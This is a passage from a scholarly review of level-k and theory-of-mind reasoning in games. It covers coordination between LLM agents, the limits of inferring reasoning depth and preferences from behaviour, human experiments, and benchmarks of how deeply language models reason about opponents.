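In one version, each agent sees only its partner's last choice. Suppose both have just chosen A. A ToM-0 agent treats its partner's choice as part of the environment and switches to B. A ToM-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A ToM-2 agent expects its partner to be a ToM-1 agent and stay with A, so it switches to B.

Two ToM-0 agents therefore switch back and forth together, and two ToM-1 agents both stay. If two agents' orders differ by one, one agent switches, the other stays, and they coordinate from then on. Every such pair scored 75, and all other pairs scored 0. Two agents choosing at random would have averaged 37.5.

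These scores follow from the definitions, so the language model contributed little beyond following them reliably. With only two options, the definitions make every even order switch and every odd order stay, so a ToM-0 agent should also score 75 with a ToM-3 agent. The score in this game depends on whether the difference in order is odd, and the study stopped at order 2, so the only odd difference it tested was one.

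The other tasks rely more on the language model. In two grid tasks, each agent had to reach its own goal without colliding with the other. In the narrower grid, one agent had to back away to let the other pass. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, two agents had to deliver onion soup. The table shows the range of the pairs' average results, each over 30 runs.

| Task | Pairs one order apart | Equal pairs and pairs two apart |
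|---|---|---|
| A or B, seeing the last choice (points) | 75 | 0 |
| A or B, seeing running totals (points) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| Wider grid (steps, at most 30) | 5.9 to 6.1 | 23.4 to 30 |
| Narrower grid (steps, at most 30) | 7.1 to 8.1 | 29.9 to 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, at most 100) | 43.8 to 51.0 | 83.5 to 100 |

The gap is large in every task, but it might be smaller with other models or less symmetric kitchens. All the agents used the same model at a setting that made its choices nearly deterministic, and the researchers made the kitchen fully symmetric, which makes it harder for similar agents to stay out of each other's way.

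A mismatch could also explain earlier results in which depth itself seemed to make agents perform worse. Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, had a project-manager agent predict what four engineer agents would do in programming tasks. They compared first-order and second-order managers across five language models, two problem sets, and two points in the work. The first-order manager predicted better in 14 of the 20 comparisons, and the second-order manager in 4. Shao and colleagues suggest that deeper agents overthink. But if the engineers paid little attention to how the manager reasoned, first-order reasoning was the right depth for predicting them. The models may also have made more mistakes in second-order reasoning, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

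### Adjusting to the partner

The adaptive agent in the same study, A-ToM, estimates its partner's order by simulating partners of orders 0, 1 and 2. Each simulation predicts the real partner's next action. The agent responds to one of these predictions, observes what the partner does, and records which simulations were wrong.

The researchers tried two standard algorithms for choosing which prediction to use. Follow-the-leader uses the simulation with the fewest errors so far. Hedge starts each simulation with a weight of 1, multiplies that weight by 1/e (about 0.37) each time the simulation makes an error, and picks a simulation with probability proportional to its weight.

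Follow-the-leader and Hedge both worked well with partners of fixed order in the A-or-B game. When agents saw only the last choice, follow-the-leader scored 75 with ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners and 70 with ToM-1 partners, which means it lost a single round. Hedge averaged 70 to 73.

Two follow-the-leader agents scored 0 when paired with each other. This follows from the algorithm's steps if ties go to the lowest order. Suppose both agents have just chosen A. Each assumes the other is a ToM-0 agent that will switch, so both stay with A. Each then concludes that the other is a ToM-1 agent that will stay, so both switch to B. Every simulation has now made one error, and the tie returns both agents to their first guess, ToM-0. Each agent's estimate fits its partner's previous move, but the partner revises its own estimate at the same time.

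Two Hedge agents averaged 68, because their random draws soon made them act differently. In the first round, they have a 4 in 9 chance of choosing different options. Once they do, all three simulations predict that the partner will repeat its choice, and the pair stays coordinated.

Randomness helped this pair more than estimating depth did. An agent that tosses a coin after every failure and repeats its choice after every success has an even chance of success in each round until it first coordinates. It therefore loses one round on average and scores about 70, whether its partner is a copy of itself or any of the fixed-order agents. So in this game, estimating the partner's order can gain an agent at most about 5 points over this simple rule, which uses no theory of mind.

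The Overcooked results are similar. When the researchers paired different types of agent with one another, agents that adjusted their depth of reasoning took 48 to 49 steps on average, while those with a fixed depth took 56 to 65. But an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without an explicit theory of mind, did about as well as the adaptive agents, taking 49 steps.

### Games in which the fit matters less

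Fit should matter less if many combinations of actions succeed. The researchers therefore added a third option, C, to the game, and agents still earned points whenever their choices differed. Equal pairs and pairs two orders apart scored 41 to 66 when they saw only the last choice, and pairs one order apart scored 47 to 74. Random play would average 50. ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents scored as little as 47 together, while ToM-0 and ToM-2 agents scored about 65, although their orders do not fit.

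The researchers also raised the language model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 in this test, which made its choices more random. Either change could have weakened the effect of fit, and the test cannot show how much each contributed.

In other games, the partners need to do the same thing. Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021), in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, simulated a stag hunt along a line of 16 positions, much like Yoshida's. Coordination was best when one hunter reasoned at level 1 and the other at level 2 or higher. A level-4 hunter mistakes a level-1 partner for a level-3 one, but this did no harm. Each higher level favours the stag more strongly, so overestimating the partner pushes a hunter towards the right choice. The hunters in this model also overestimated small probabilities, which made the risky stag more attractive, so depth of reasoning was not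 the only reason they coordinated.

In the stag hunt, the best response to a partner who hunts the stag is to hunt it too, so further steps of reasoning lead to the same action. In the A-or-B game, by contrast, each further step reverses the agent's choice, and in rock-paper-scissors each step moves it to the next option in the cycle. Deeper reasoning is therefore harmless when the choice settles, but it can worsen results when the choice keeps changing.

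### Why GR2's result seems to favour depth

Wen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, stating as a corollary that higher-level strategies in GR2 weakly dominate lower-level ones. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Higher levels of level-k reasoning do not always meet this standard. Against a large group of level-0 players in the two-thirds game, the level-1 guess of 33.3 is right, while the level-3 guess of 14.8 misses by more than 18. In the A-or-B game with a ToM-0 partner, a ToM-1 agent scores 75 and a ToM-2 agent scores 0.

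The claim is much more plausible under the conditions Wen and colleagues have in mind, one of which is that the opponent reasons at the expected level. A level-k agent's exact best response to a level k−1 opponent must do at least as well as any response a shallower version of the agent would choose. An agent should therefore reason one level above its opponent, as the studies of fit also found. Even then, GR2's approximations can make a deeper agent do worse than a shallower one. The extra term in its training objective is meant to prevent this, and in the guessing game the agents learned worse without it.

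The other condition is that a lower level has already reached an equilibrium without randomising, because deeper reasoning then changes nothing. This works in the guessing game, which has only one equilibrium. The A-or-B game has two, since either agent can choose A while the other chooses B. When two ToM-1 agents have both just chosen A, each settles on the equilibrium in which it stays with A and the other switches to B. These equilibria are different, so both agents choose A again and earn nothing.

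GR2's agents also train together for many rounds, during which their lower levels change, while the fixed-order language-model agents follow the same rule throughout. Training can therefore remove a mismatch that would persist between agents that had not trained together.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would vary the orders of both agents independently, from 0 to at least 4, in a stag hunt, the A-or-B game and rock-paper-scissors. If depth itself helps, an agent's score should rise with its own order, whatever its partner's order. If the match between the two orders matters instead, the score should peak when the agent is one order above its partner and then fall, at least in the games where further reasoning keeps changing the choice. Pairing a ToM-3 agent with a ToM-0 agent in the A-or-B game would show whether the orders have to be exactly one apart or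 only an odd number apart.

The experiment should vary the number of options and the randomness of choice separately, and use several language models alongside programmed agents that follow the definitions exactly. It should also include shallow agents that use the same amount of computation to remember past moves, and agents that simply randomise after a failure. If those agents do as well as the deep reasoners, the extra orders of reasoning are not worth the computation, even where they suit the partner.

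## Whether reasoning ability can be read from behaviour

An agent that adjusts its depth of reasoning to its partner's must infer that depth from the partner's actions. The Bayesian methods described earlier usually find the right level when a simulated partner follows one of the policies they consider. It is less clear whether an observer can infer the depth of an agent whose policy nobody has specified, because agents that reason differently often act alike.

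### Why the levels run out

Suppose that level-0 players choose A in the A-or-B game, which rewards players for choosing differently from each other. Level 1 then chooses B, level 2 chooses A and level 3 chooses B. An observer who sees a player choose A learns only that the player's level is even, however often the player repeats the choice.

Something similar happens in every finite game. Take a symmetric two-player game with m actions, in which level 0 plays one particular action, each higher level plays an exact best response, and a fixed rule breaks ties. The action at level k then depends only on the action one level below:

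aₖ = BR(aₖ₋₁)

There are only m actions, so two of the m + 1 levels from 0 to m must choose the same one. Call these levels i and j, with i < j. Levels i + 1 and j + 1 respond to that same action, so they also choose alike, and the same holds for each later pair. From level i onwards, the sequence of actions repeats every j − i levels. A single choice can therefore sort players into at most m groups, however many levels there are.

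In some games the sequence settles on one action instead of cycling. Georganas and colleagues designed "undercutting games" to measure levels. In one of them, both players name a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 by naming one less than the opponent if the opponent names 4 or lower, and by naming 4 if the opponent names anything higher. If level-0 players choose at random, level 1 names 4, level 2 names 3, level 3 names 2, and all deeper levels name 1. Someone who names 1 might have reasoned four or more steps, or might have found the equilibrium some other way. A longer list of numbers separates more levels, and some games separate ten, but any finite list can separate only a finite number of levels.

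Combining games extends the range. Suppose level 0 plays A in the A-or-B game and rock in rock-paper-scissors:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock |

The first game separates the levels into two groups and the second into three. Together they separate six, because the pair of choices does not repeat until level 6. This works only if a player reasons to the same depth in both games, which is a strong assumption about people.

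### Noise that looks like another level

When choices are noisy, behaviour no longer repeats exactly across levels. Suppose the A-or-B game pays 1 when the choices differ, level 0 always plays A, and every higher level follows the softmax rule with choice precision λ = 1. Levels 1 to 4 then choose A about 27, 61, 44 and 53 percent of the time. An observer could in principle tell level 2 from level 4, but would need to see well over a hundred choices.

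But the observer would also have to know λ. With a λ of about 1.5, a level-4 player chooses A 62 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as a level-2 player with a λ of 1, so no amount of data from this game alone can show which of the two is playing.

The same ambiguity appears in the largest collection of human choices in matrix games. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* covers 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 games, each against a new opponent and without feedback. The researchers scored each model from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (a neural network trained on the same choices). The models in the table allow for noisy choice and risk aversion, with the same settings in every game.

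| Assumed depth | Players expect others to be as noisy as themselves | Expected noise estimated separately |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 82 | – |
| Two steps | 79 | 86 |
| Three steps | 79 | 86.5 |
| No limit (quantal response equilibrium) | 78 | 86 |

If the model assumes that players expect others to be as noisy as themselves, one step of reasoning fits best. If it instead estimates separately how noisy players expect others to be, two steps, three steps and an equilibrium with no limit on depth fit almost equally well. Depth of reasoning and expected noise are hard to separate because a level-2 player who expects a completely noisy opponent expects random play, and so acts exactly like a level-1 player. A level-2 player who expects a fairly noisy opponent acts somewhere between level 1 and level 2.

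The way researchers model noise can also bias estimates towards level 1. Georganas and colleagues point out that a level-1 player, who expects random play, loses little by choosing slightly wrong, so the softmax rule predicts a wide spread of level-1 choices. Higher-level players expect a specific action, so they lose more from a mistake and their predicted choices are more concentrated. A stray choice is therefore more likely to be classified as level 1. Even with randomly generated data, level 1 would typically be the most common level, so its frequency in published estimates may be partly an artefact of the noise model.

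### A wrong guess about level 0

Most estimates are based on the assumption that level-0 players choose uniformly at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, argue that this is implausible in many games. For example, even people who ignore their opponent are unlikely to choose an action that always gives everyone a very low payoff. The assumption affects how higher levels are modelled, and it also matters directly because a substantial share of people may play at level 0.

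In the three-action game from Hartford's paper, Bottom has the highest average payoff against random play, so it is the level-1 choice if level-0 players choose at random. Top is the best reply to Bottom, which makes it the level-2 choice. But if level-0 players simply pick the action with the largest payoff in the table, Bottom is the level-0 choice and Top is the level-1 choice, so each action indicates one fewer step of reasoning.

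Wright and Leyton-Brown let level-0 players weigh several simple features of each action, such as its best possible payoff, its worst possible payoff and how fair its outcomes are. Players can assess these features without predicting what the opponent wants. They searched a large space of such rules using 13,863 choices from ten earlier studies, and settled on a weighted sum with four weights to estimate. This rule greatly improved the predictions of several models built on levels of reasoning.

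A better level 0 makes the estimated levels more credible, but modellers still have to restrict what it can be. Georganas and colleagues note that a modeller who may choose any level-0 behaviour can set it equal to whatever people did, and the model then fits perfectly with everyone at level 0. In their undercutting games, changing level 0 at least shifts all the levels by the same amount, so the ranking of players stays the same even if their estimated levels change.

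### Any behaviour fits any goal

If the observer does not know the agent's goals either, the problem gets much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how the agent reasons, including its depth, its noise and its biases. The observer knows the agent's whole policy, π, and looks for pairs that satisfy

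p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function, this equation is satisfied by the planner p that ignores its input and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

A second construction is more troubling because it keeps all the structure of the correct answer. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Reversing both halves of a pair then cancels out:

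(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Take a chess player who loses every game. He might want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can produce the policy with a few more instructions, by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Several absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, so under this description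 the agent never makes a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct pair is more complex than these, because it has to specify every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this claim with examples but do not prove it. Even if the claim is false, a preference for simplicity cannot choose between an agent's goals and their exact opposites, because the reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct pair is short, but one would have to know the correct pair first.

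An observer who does not know an agent's goal may be unable to tell how deeply it reasons, even if everyone is rational. For example, suppose hide-and-seek is played with two places, a wall and a tree, and level-0 hiders and seekers both go to the wall. A level-1 hider goes to the tree to avoid the seeker. A level-1 seeker goes to the wall, and a level-2 seeker goes to the tree. An observer who sees someone at the tree, and does not know their role, cannot tell whether they used one step of reasoning or two.

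### Assumptions that make inference possible

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring reasoning ability from behaviour. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a minimal set of them.

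Many methods already allow for a reversed planner. In the softmax rule, this is an agent with a negative λ, who prefers worse actions. If its payoffs are also reversed, it chooses each action with the same probability as the original agent, since (−λ)·(−U) = λ·U. Modellers remove this possibility by requiring λ to be positive. No behaviour could justify that requirement, but few people would object to it. Assumptions about depth of reasoning are more contentious, and in Tian and colleagues' traffic data they changed what the drivers appeared to want.

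If an agent plans perfectly, watching it in enough different environments reveals its reward function, apart from changes that don't affect its behaviour, such as doubling every reward. Without an assumption about how the agent plans, more environments do not help. They reveal more of its policy, but that policy can still be split into a planner and a reward function in the same ways as before.

Knowing the players' goals helps more. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can change them. If a player responds to the change, a planner that ignores rewards is ruled out, and if the player moves towards the better-paid action, so is a reversed planner. Experiments with money can therefore provide some evidence about depth of reasoning, provided that players care mainly about the money and reason in the same way before and after the change. It is not always safe to assume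 that they care mainly about the money. In the large matrix-game study, inequality between the two players' highest possible payoffs had the largest weight among the features associated with noisy choice. The researchers treat inequality as a source of difficulty, but some players may have been choosing what seemed fair.

An observer could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. Both algorithms lead her to call, but they use different information, so inspecting her internal workings could show which one she follows. This is realistic for an artificial agent, although the observer still has to establish what the internal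 quantities represent.

### Whether people have a stable level

Evidence from several games can be combined only if a player's depth of reasoning stays the same across them. Georganas and colleagues tested whether it does with 116 students, who each played four undercutting games and six two-person guessing games. The table shows how often a person's estimated level was the same in two games, and how often it would be the same if levels were drawn at random.

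| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting games and guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

People's rankings by level were no more stable than the levels themselves. When two people were compared across two undercutting games, the one with the higher level in one game also had the higher level in the other 45 percent of the time and the lower level 13 percent of the time, with ties making up the rest. Between the two families of games, the order reversed slightly more often than it held. Tests of intelligence, memory and reading emotions from people's eyes generally did not predict a person's level in either family.

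These results might mean that people's depth of reasoning changes, or that the guessing games measure it badly. In one game, a player picks a number from 100 to 500 and tries to match 0.7 times the opponent's number. The opponent picks from 300 to 900 and tries to match 1.3 times the player's number. If level 0 guesses the middle of its range, the player guesses 420 at level 1, 273 at level 2 and 382 at level 3. A guess of 400 is almost equally far from levels 1 and 3, so the level assigned to it depends on the model of noise. Only 14 percent of all guesses exactly matched the number for any level or for the equilibrium.

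Some players may not have been reasoning in steps. When Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did, behaviour did not change significantly, and very few players picked that choice. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of guessing game, 49 percent of guesses matched a predicted number exactly. Those players had received longer instructions and passed a test on calculating best responses. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb for games and that instructions or the layout of a game can trigger step-by-step reasoning. If so, a player's estimated level may partly reflect the training given in the experiment.

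*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* offers another explanation for differences between games. The researchers used a neural network to set the noise for each game from its payoffs, and kept reasoning depth at two steps in every game. This raised the score from 86 to 96, and letting depth vary too added only one point. People may therefore reason about equally far in easy and hard games but make more mistakes in the hard ones. In a further experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on the researchers' complexity index, although both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

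This does not show that people reason exactly two steps. An equilibrium model with no limit on depth scored up to 95 when its noise varied by game. A network that can adjust the noise in every game may also fit real differences in depth as noise. Because the study compared games rather than people, it cannot show whether one person consistently reasons further than another.

### Depth as a choice

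A person's depth of reasoning could also vary for good reasons. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) models players who act as if they weigh the benefit of thinking further against the effort it takes. The effort depends on the player's ability, and the benefit depends on the payoffs. Suppose the first four steps take a player 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of effort. If each step is worth 3 units to her, she stops after two. If higher stakes make each step worth 6, she stops after three.

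As in the guessing game, a player's choice also depends on how far she expects her opponent to reason. In a level-k hierarchy, her observed level is either the depth she has reached or one more than the depth she expects of her opponent, whichever is smaller. It is therefore at best a lower bound on her ability, as in Buergi's and Yoshida's experiments.

Alaoui and Penta's own experiment, which varied what players believed about payoffs and opponents, supported the model. Camerer and colleagues' finding that higher stakes raised the estimated level also fits it. But Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020), in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, found that financial incentives made no difference to how well people played hide-and-seek against learning algorithms, although the same people responded to money in other mental tasks.

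People's beliefs about their opponent can matter even when the opponent stays the same. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had 26 people play against four algorithms: a random sequence that favoured one option 65 percent of the time, and ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents. The players believed they were looking for another person behind a wall or a tree in one version, and choosing between two slot machines in the other. The algorithms, the two options and the feedback were equivalent in both versions.

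Over 60 rounds, the players averaged about 31 correct choices when they thought they faced a person and 29 when they thought they faced slot machines. The gap is small but statistically significant, and was largest against the ToM-1 agent. Models with a theory of mind fitted the players' choices best only when the players thought they faced a person. An observer who saw only the slot-machine games would therefore have underestimated what the players could do.

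Everyone played the social version first, so tiredness might explain some of the difference. But players did equally well in both versions against the biased random sequence, which makes a general loss of attention less likely. Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues later tested 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults. The non-autistic players again did better in the social version, but only against the ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents. The autistic players did about equally well in both versions. Across the two groups, the version had no significant effect on estimated depth of reasoning. The effect on scores is therefore better established than the explanation that people reason more deeply about other people.

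### Measuring depth when the answer is known

A convincing test would begin with one team building artificial agents and setting their reasoning depth, noise and level-0 assumption. A second team would then estimate the agents' depth from their choices alone. Some of the agents should not reason in levels at all, such as agents that copy the last winning move, because a good method must also recognise when depth is the wrong description.

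To read reasoning ability from behaviour, researchers would need to measure each confounding factor separately. They could first tell players the opponent's exact move and ask for the best reply. Since this requires no prediction, any mistakes would come from noise or misunderstanding. They could then ask players what they expect from someone who gives the game no thought, which would measure level 0 instead of assuming it. Finally, they could describe the opponent as a program of level 1, then level 2, and so on, until the player's replies stop being correct. That point would estimate the player's limit, while ordinary games against strangers would show how many levels the player normally uses.

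A test of whether reasoning depth is a stable trait should use games in which each level of reasoning leads to a clearly different answer, and the same people should return weeks later to play new games at several stakes. If depth is stable, a person's maximum depth in one family of games should predict their choices in another better than the noise in their choices alone does. If only the noise carries over, or nothing does, an agent that meets a stranger would do better to estimate how the stranger behaves in the current game than to assign them a level.

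## How deeply language models reason about other players

A language model can follow an instruction to reason to a particular depth, as the agents in the A-or-B game did. It is less clear whether a model has a usual depth of its own that another player could estimate and use to predict its choices. In recent experiments, several models reasoned up to ten steps when researchers told them how deeply their opponent would reason. Without that information, a model's apparent depth varied with the game, the prompt and the method of measurement.

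### Games with a different answer for each level

Researchers often test language models on famous games, such as guessing two thirds of the average. Models have probably seen many discussions of these games in training, so a good answer may come from memory. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites work by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing a game's well-known strategy even after new payoffs had changed the equilibrium.

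Another difficulty is that different levels can choose the same action, as in the A-or-B game. *K-Level Reasoning* (2025) prompts language models to reason recursively about their opponents in guessing, auction and negotiation games. Zhang and Sarkar show that a simplified version of its negotiation game cannot separate level 2 from level 0. Suppose two players each demand a share of 10 coins and get nothing if their demands total more than 10. If a level-0 player demands 6, a level-1 player demands the remaining 4, and a level-2 player, responding to level 1, also demands 6.

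They therefore look for games that are level-K distinguishable, meaning that the levels from 0 to K all choose different actions:

aᵢ ≠ aⱼ whenever 0 ≤ i < j ≤ K

They designed a new game, Ring 11–20, to meet this condition up to level 9. Five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a number from 1 to 20. A player earns the number they chose, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than their left neighbour's number, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than their right neighbour's. Level-0 players ignore the bonuses and choose 20. A level-1 player expects 20 from both neighbours and chooses 17, for a total of 27. The choices at levels 0 to 9 are

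20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

and level 10 returns to 20. The jump from 11 to 18 occurs because undercutting 11 by 3 would earn only 8 + 10 = 18. Choosing 20 would earn 20, and choosing 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21. A model that noticed the first few numbers falling by 3 and simply continued the pattern would answer 8 at level 4, so the game can distinguish working through the steps from extending a sequence.

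Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three existing games for two players:

- In the modified 11–20 game, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and earn that number, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent or 8 for being exactly 1 below. The choices fall from 70 at level 0 to 50 at level 10.
- In the all-pay auction, players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids whether they win or lose. The bids rise from 0 to 10, one per level.
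- In the Nash demand game, players demand from 1 to 20 out of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower demander gets 80 percent of their demand and the other gets nothing. The demands fall by one per level from 20 to 11, and then to 9 at level 10.

### Ten steps when the opponent's level is known

The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and the correct answer was the action one level higher. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions but received no description. Each model played 20 times against each level in each game and condition. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the researchers counted as correct.

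| Game | Told the level: DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen | Told the level: Sonnet 4.6 | Shown past actions: all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 88.5–91% | 49% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 71–87% | 41% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 87.5–92.5% | 54% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 83.5–88% | 49% | 0.5–2.5% |

Three of the models usually reached the right depth when the opponent's level was known, although Gemma became less reliable at levels 9 and 10. The ring game's results suggest that they worked through the steps, since a model that kept subtracting 3 would be right only at levels 1 to 3, or a third of the time.

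Sonnet 4.6 answered one level too low whenever the correct level was above 4. Its written reasoning shows that it computed each best response correctly but ended the chain one step early. This doesn't look like a limit on depth, because its answers kept rising with the opponent's level instead of staying at level 4, as they would if it could reason only four steps.

The wording of the prompt may have caused this. The prompt described the thinking of opponents at levels 0 to 3 in ordinary language. From level 4 upwards, it gave the level as a number and explained that each level best-responds to the one below. Sonnet's errors also began at level 4, and Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the depth.

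The numbered prompts also gave the models most of the method by supplying a rule and stating how many times to apply it. The results are useful evidence of what a model can do, but not of how far it would reason about an unfamiliar player.

### Inferring the level from past actions

Accuracy fell sharply in two of the games when the models had to work out the opponent's level for themselves. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring depth from behaviour is much harder for these models than reasoning to a known depth, but their scoring may understate how well the models did.

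The opponents in this condition chose noisily, by the softmax rule, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a choice precision of 1, 3 or 10. The table shows the results for 10, the most precise setting, where a level-4 bidder in the all-pay auction still bids 4 only about 63 percent of the time, 5 about 23 percent, and 6 or more about 13 percent. The scoring counts 5 as the correct reply, but a bid of 5 earns about 4.0 on average, while a bid of 6 earns about 4.9 because it also beats the opponent's bids of 5. Between 77.5 and 89.5 percent of the models' bids were within one level of the scored answer, as one would expect if they often bid one higher for this reason.

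The gap is wider in the Nash demand game. A level-3 opponent demands 17 in under half of cases and usually demands less in the rest. The scored reply, 16, earns about 5.7 on average, while a demand of 13 earns about 9.4. In the modified 11–20 game, by contrast, a level-4 opponent chooses the number for its level about 94 percent of the time, so the scored reply is also the most profitable. The models scored best in that game.

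The same problem affects an apparent failure at level 10. Against a level-9 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, the answer scored as correct is 50, but the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 attempts. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as a return to the level-0 choice. However, 50 earns only about 68.3 against this noisy opponent, while 70 always earns at least 70. The models may therefore have scored low partly because they replied sensibly to the whole range of the opponent's likely actions.

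Zhang and Sarkar also looked for explicit mentalizing, meaning written reasoning in which the model considers what the opponent expects it to do. Every model was more accurate in the attempts where it did this:

| Model | Attempts with explicit mentalizing | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 40% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28% | 30% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 21% | 16% |
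| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 66% | 21% | 10% |

The researchers did not control whether the models mentalized, so the difference may have another cause. For example, models might mentalize more often in games where the scored answer is easier to reach. Comparing the models also gives little support for a causal link. Sonnet mentalized least, but it was about 21 percent accurate overall in this condition, compared with 17 or 18 percent for the others.

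### Depth when nobody specifies it

Other studies give models a game without describing the opponent and estimate their depth of reasoning from their choices. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, play 15 games for 30 rounds each. Their estimates of the mean level ranged from about 0.7 to 1.1 with a level-k model and from about 0.4 to 1.2 with a Poisson cognitive hierarchy. These levels are far lower than those in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, but the *CHBench* prompts required the models to answer with a single number and no written reasoning.

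Each model's estimated level barely changed with its opponent. Liu, Du and colleagues take this as a sign that their benchmark is robust, but the prompt in the basic version contained no information about the opponent or the earlier rounds, so the models had nothing to adapt to. Showing them the earlier rounds raised the average level of all six models. They may not have been reasoning more deeply, since a player who only counts the opponent's past moves and responds to the most common one would also look less random, and so less like level 0. Letting each model discuss the game with another copy of itself acting as an adviser lowered the estimates for five of the six.

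A model's guesses can suggest a different depth of reasoning from its explanations. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had language models play a two-player version of the two-thirds game. GPT-4o's average guess was 11.2, which corresponds to level 3.7 if a level-0 player guesses 50. When GPT-4o counted the nested beliefs in its own explanations, the average was 2.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku's guesses gave a lower level (1.3) than its explanations (2.2).

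Zhang and Sarkar found that models' actions matched their reasoning much more closely when the models knew the opponent's level. Their measure compares the number a model predicts its opponent will choose with the number it then chooses, and excludes attempts where either is unclear. The two-player guessing game is also a poor test of depth, because the lower guess always wins, so 0 is safe whatever the opponent does. None of the models chose 0, while about 10 percent of students and 36 percent of professionals did in an earlier experiment.

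### Whether models keep to one level

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) argues that a language model associates a level of reasoning with each type of game during training, retrieves that level when it recognises such a game, and does not revise it as play continues. If so, an opponent could learn the model's level for a type of game once and rely on it from then on.

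Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). In the two-thirds game, each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels. Raising the temperature only widened the clusters. Larger models tended to guess lower, but the largest guessed 44.4 at every temperature. That guess is level 2 if a level-0 player guesses 100, and only about level 0.3 if a level-0 player guesses 50.

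Evidence from a public goods game indicates that models do not revise their level of reasoning. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so a contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor more than it returns. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But when told in the prompt that it was the final round, it nearly always contributed its usual amount, although nobody could reward or punish it afterwards.

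These results fit a fixed habit, but they are weak evidence about levels of reasoning. A player who cares only about their own tokens should contribute nothing whatever the others do, so players at every level from 1 upwards would make the same choice. The models also played with copies of themselves. If all four copies contribute steadily, each observes what it predicted and has little reason to revise its beliefs. When Teo instead told the largest model what others had contributed on average, its own contributions matched changes in that average about as closely as many people's do.

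Teo's conclusion also may not extend to stronger models. Teo notes that models in a larger benchmark by Affonso (2026) did stop cooperating in the last round. Sohail and colleagues' GPT-5 agents changed their depth of reasoning to suit their opponent, which a player with one fixed level of reasoning for each game would not do.

### Recursion or extrapolation

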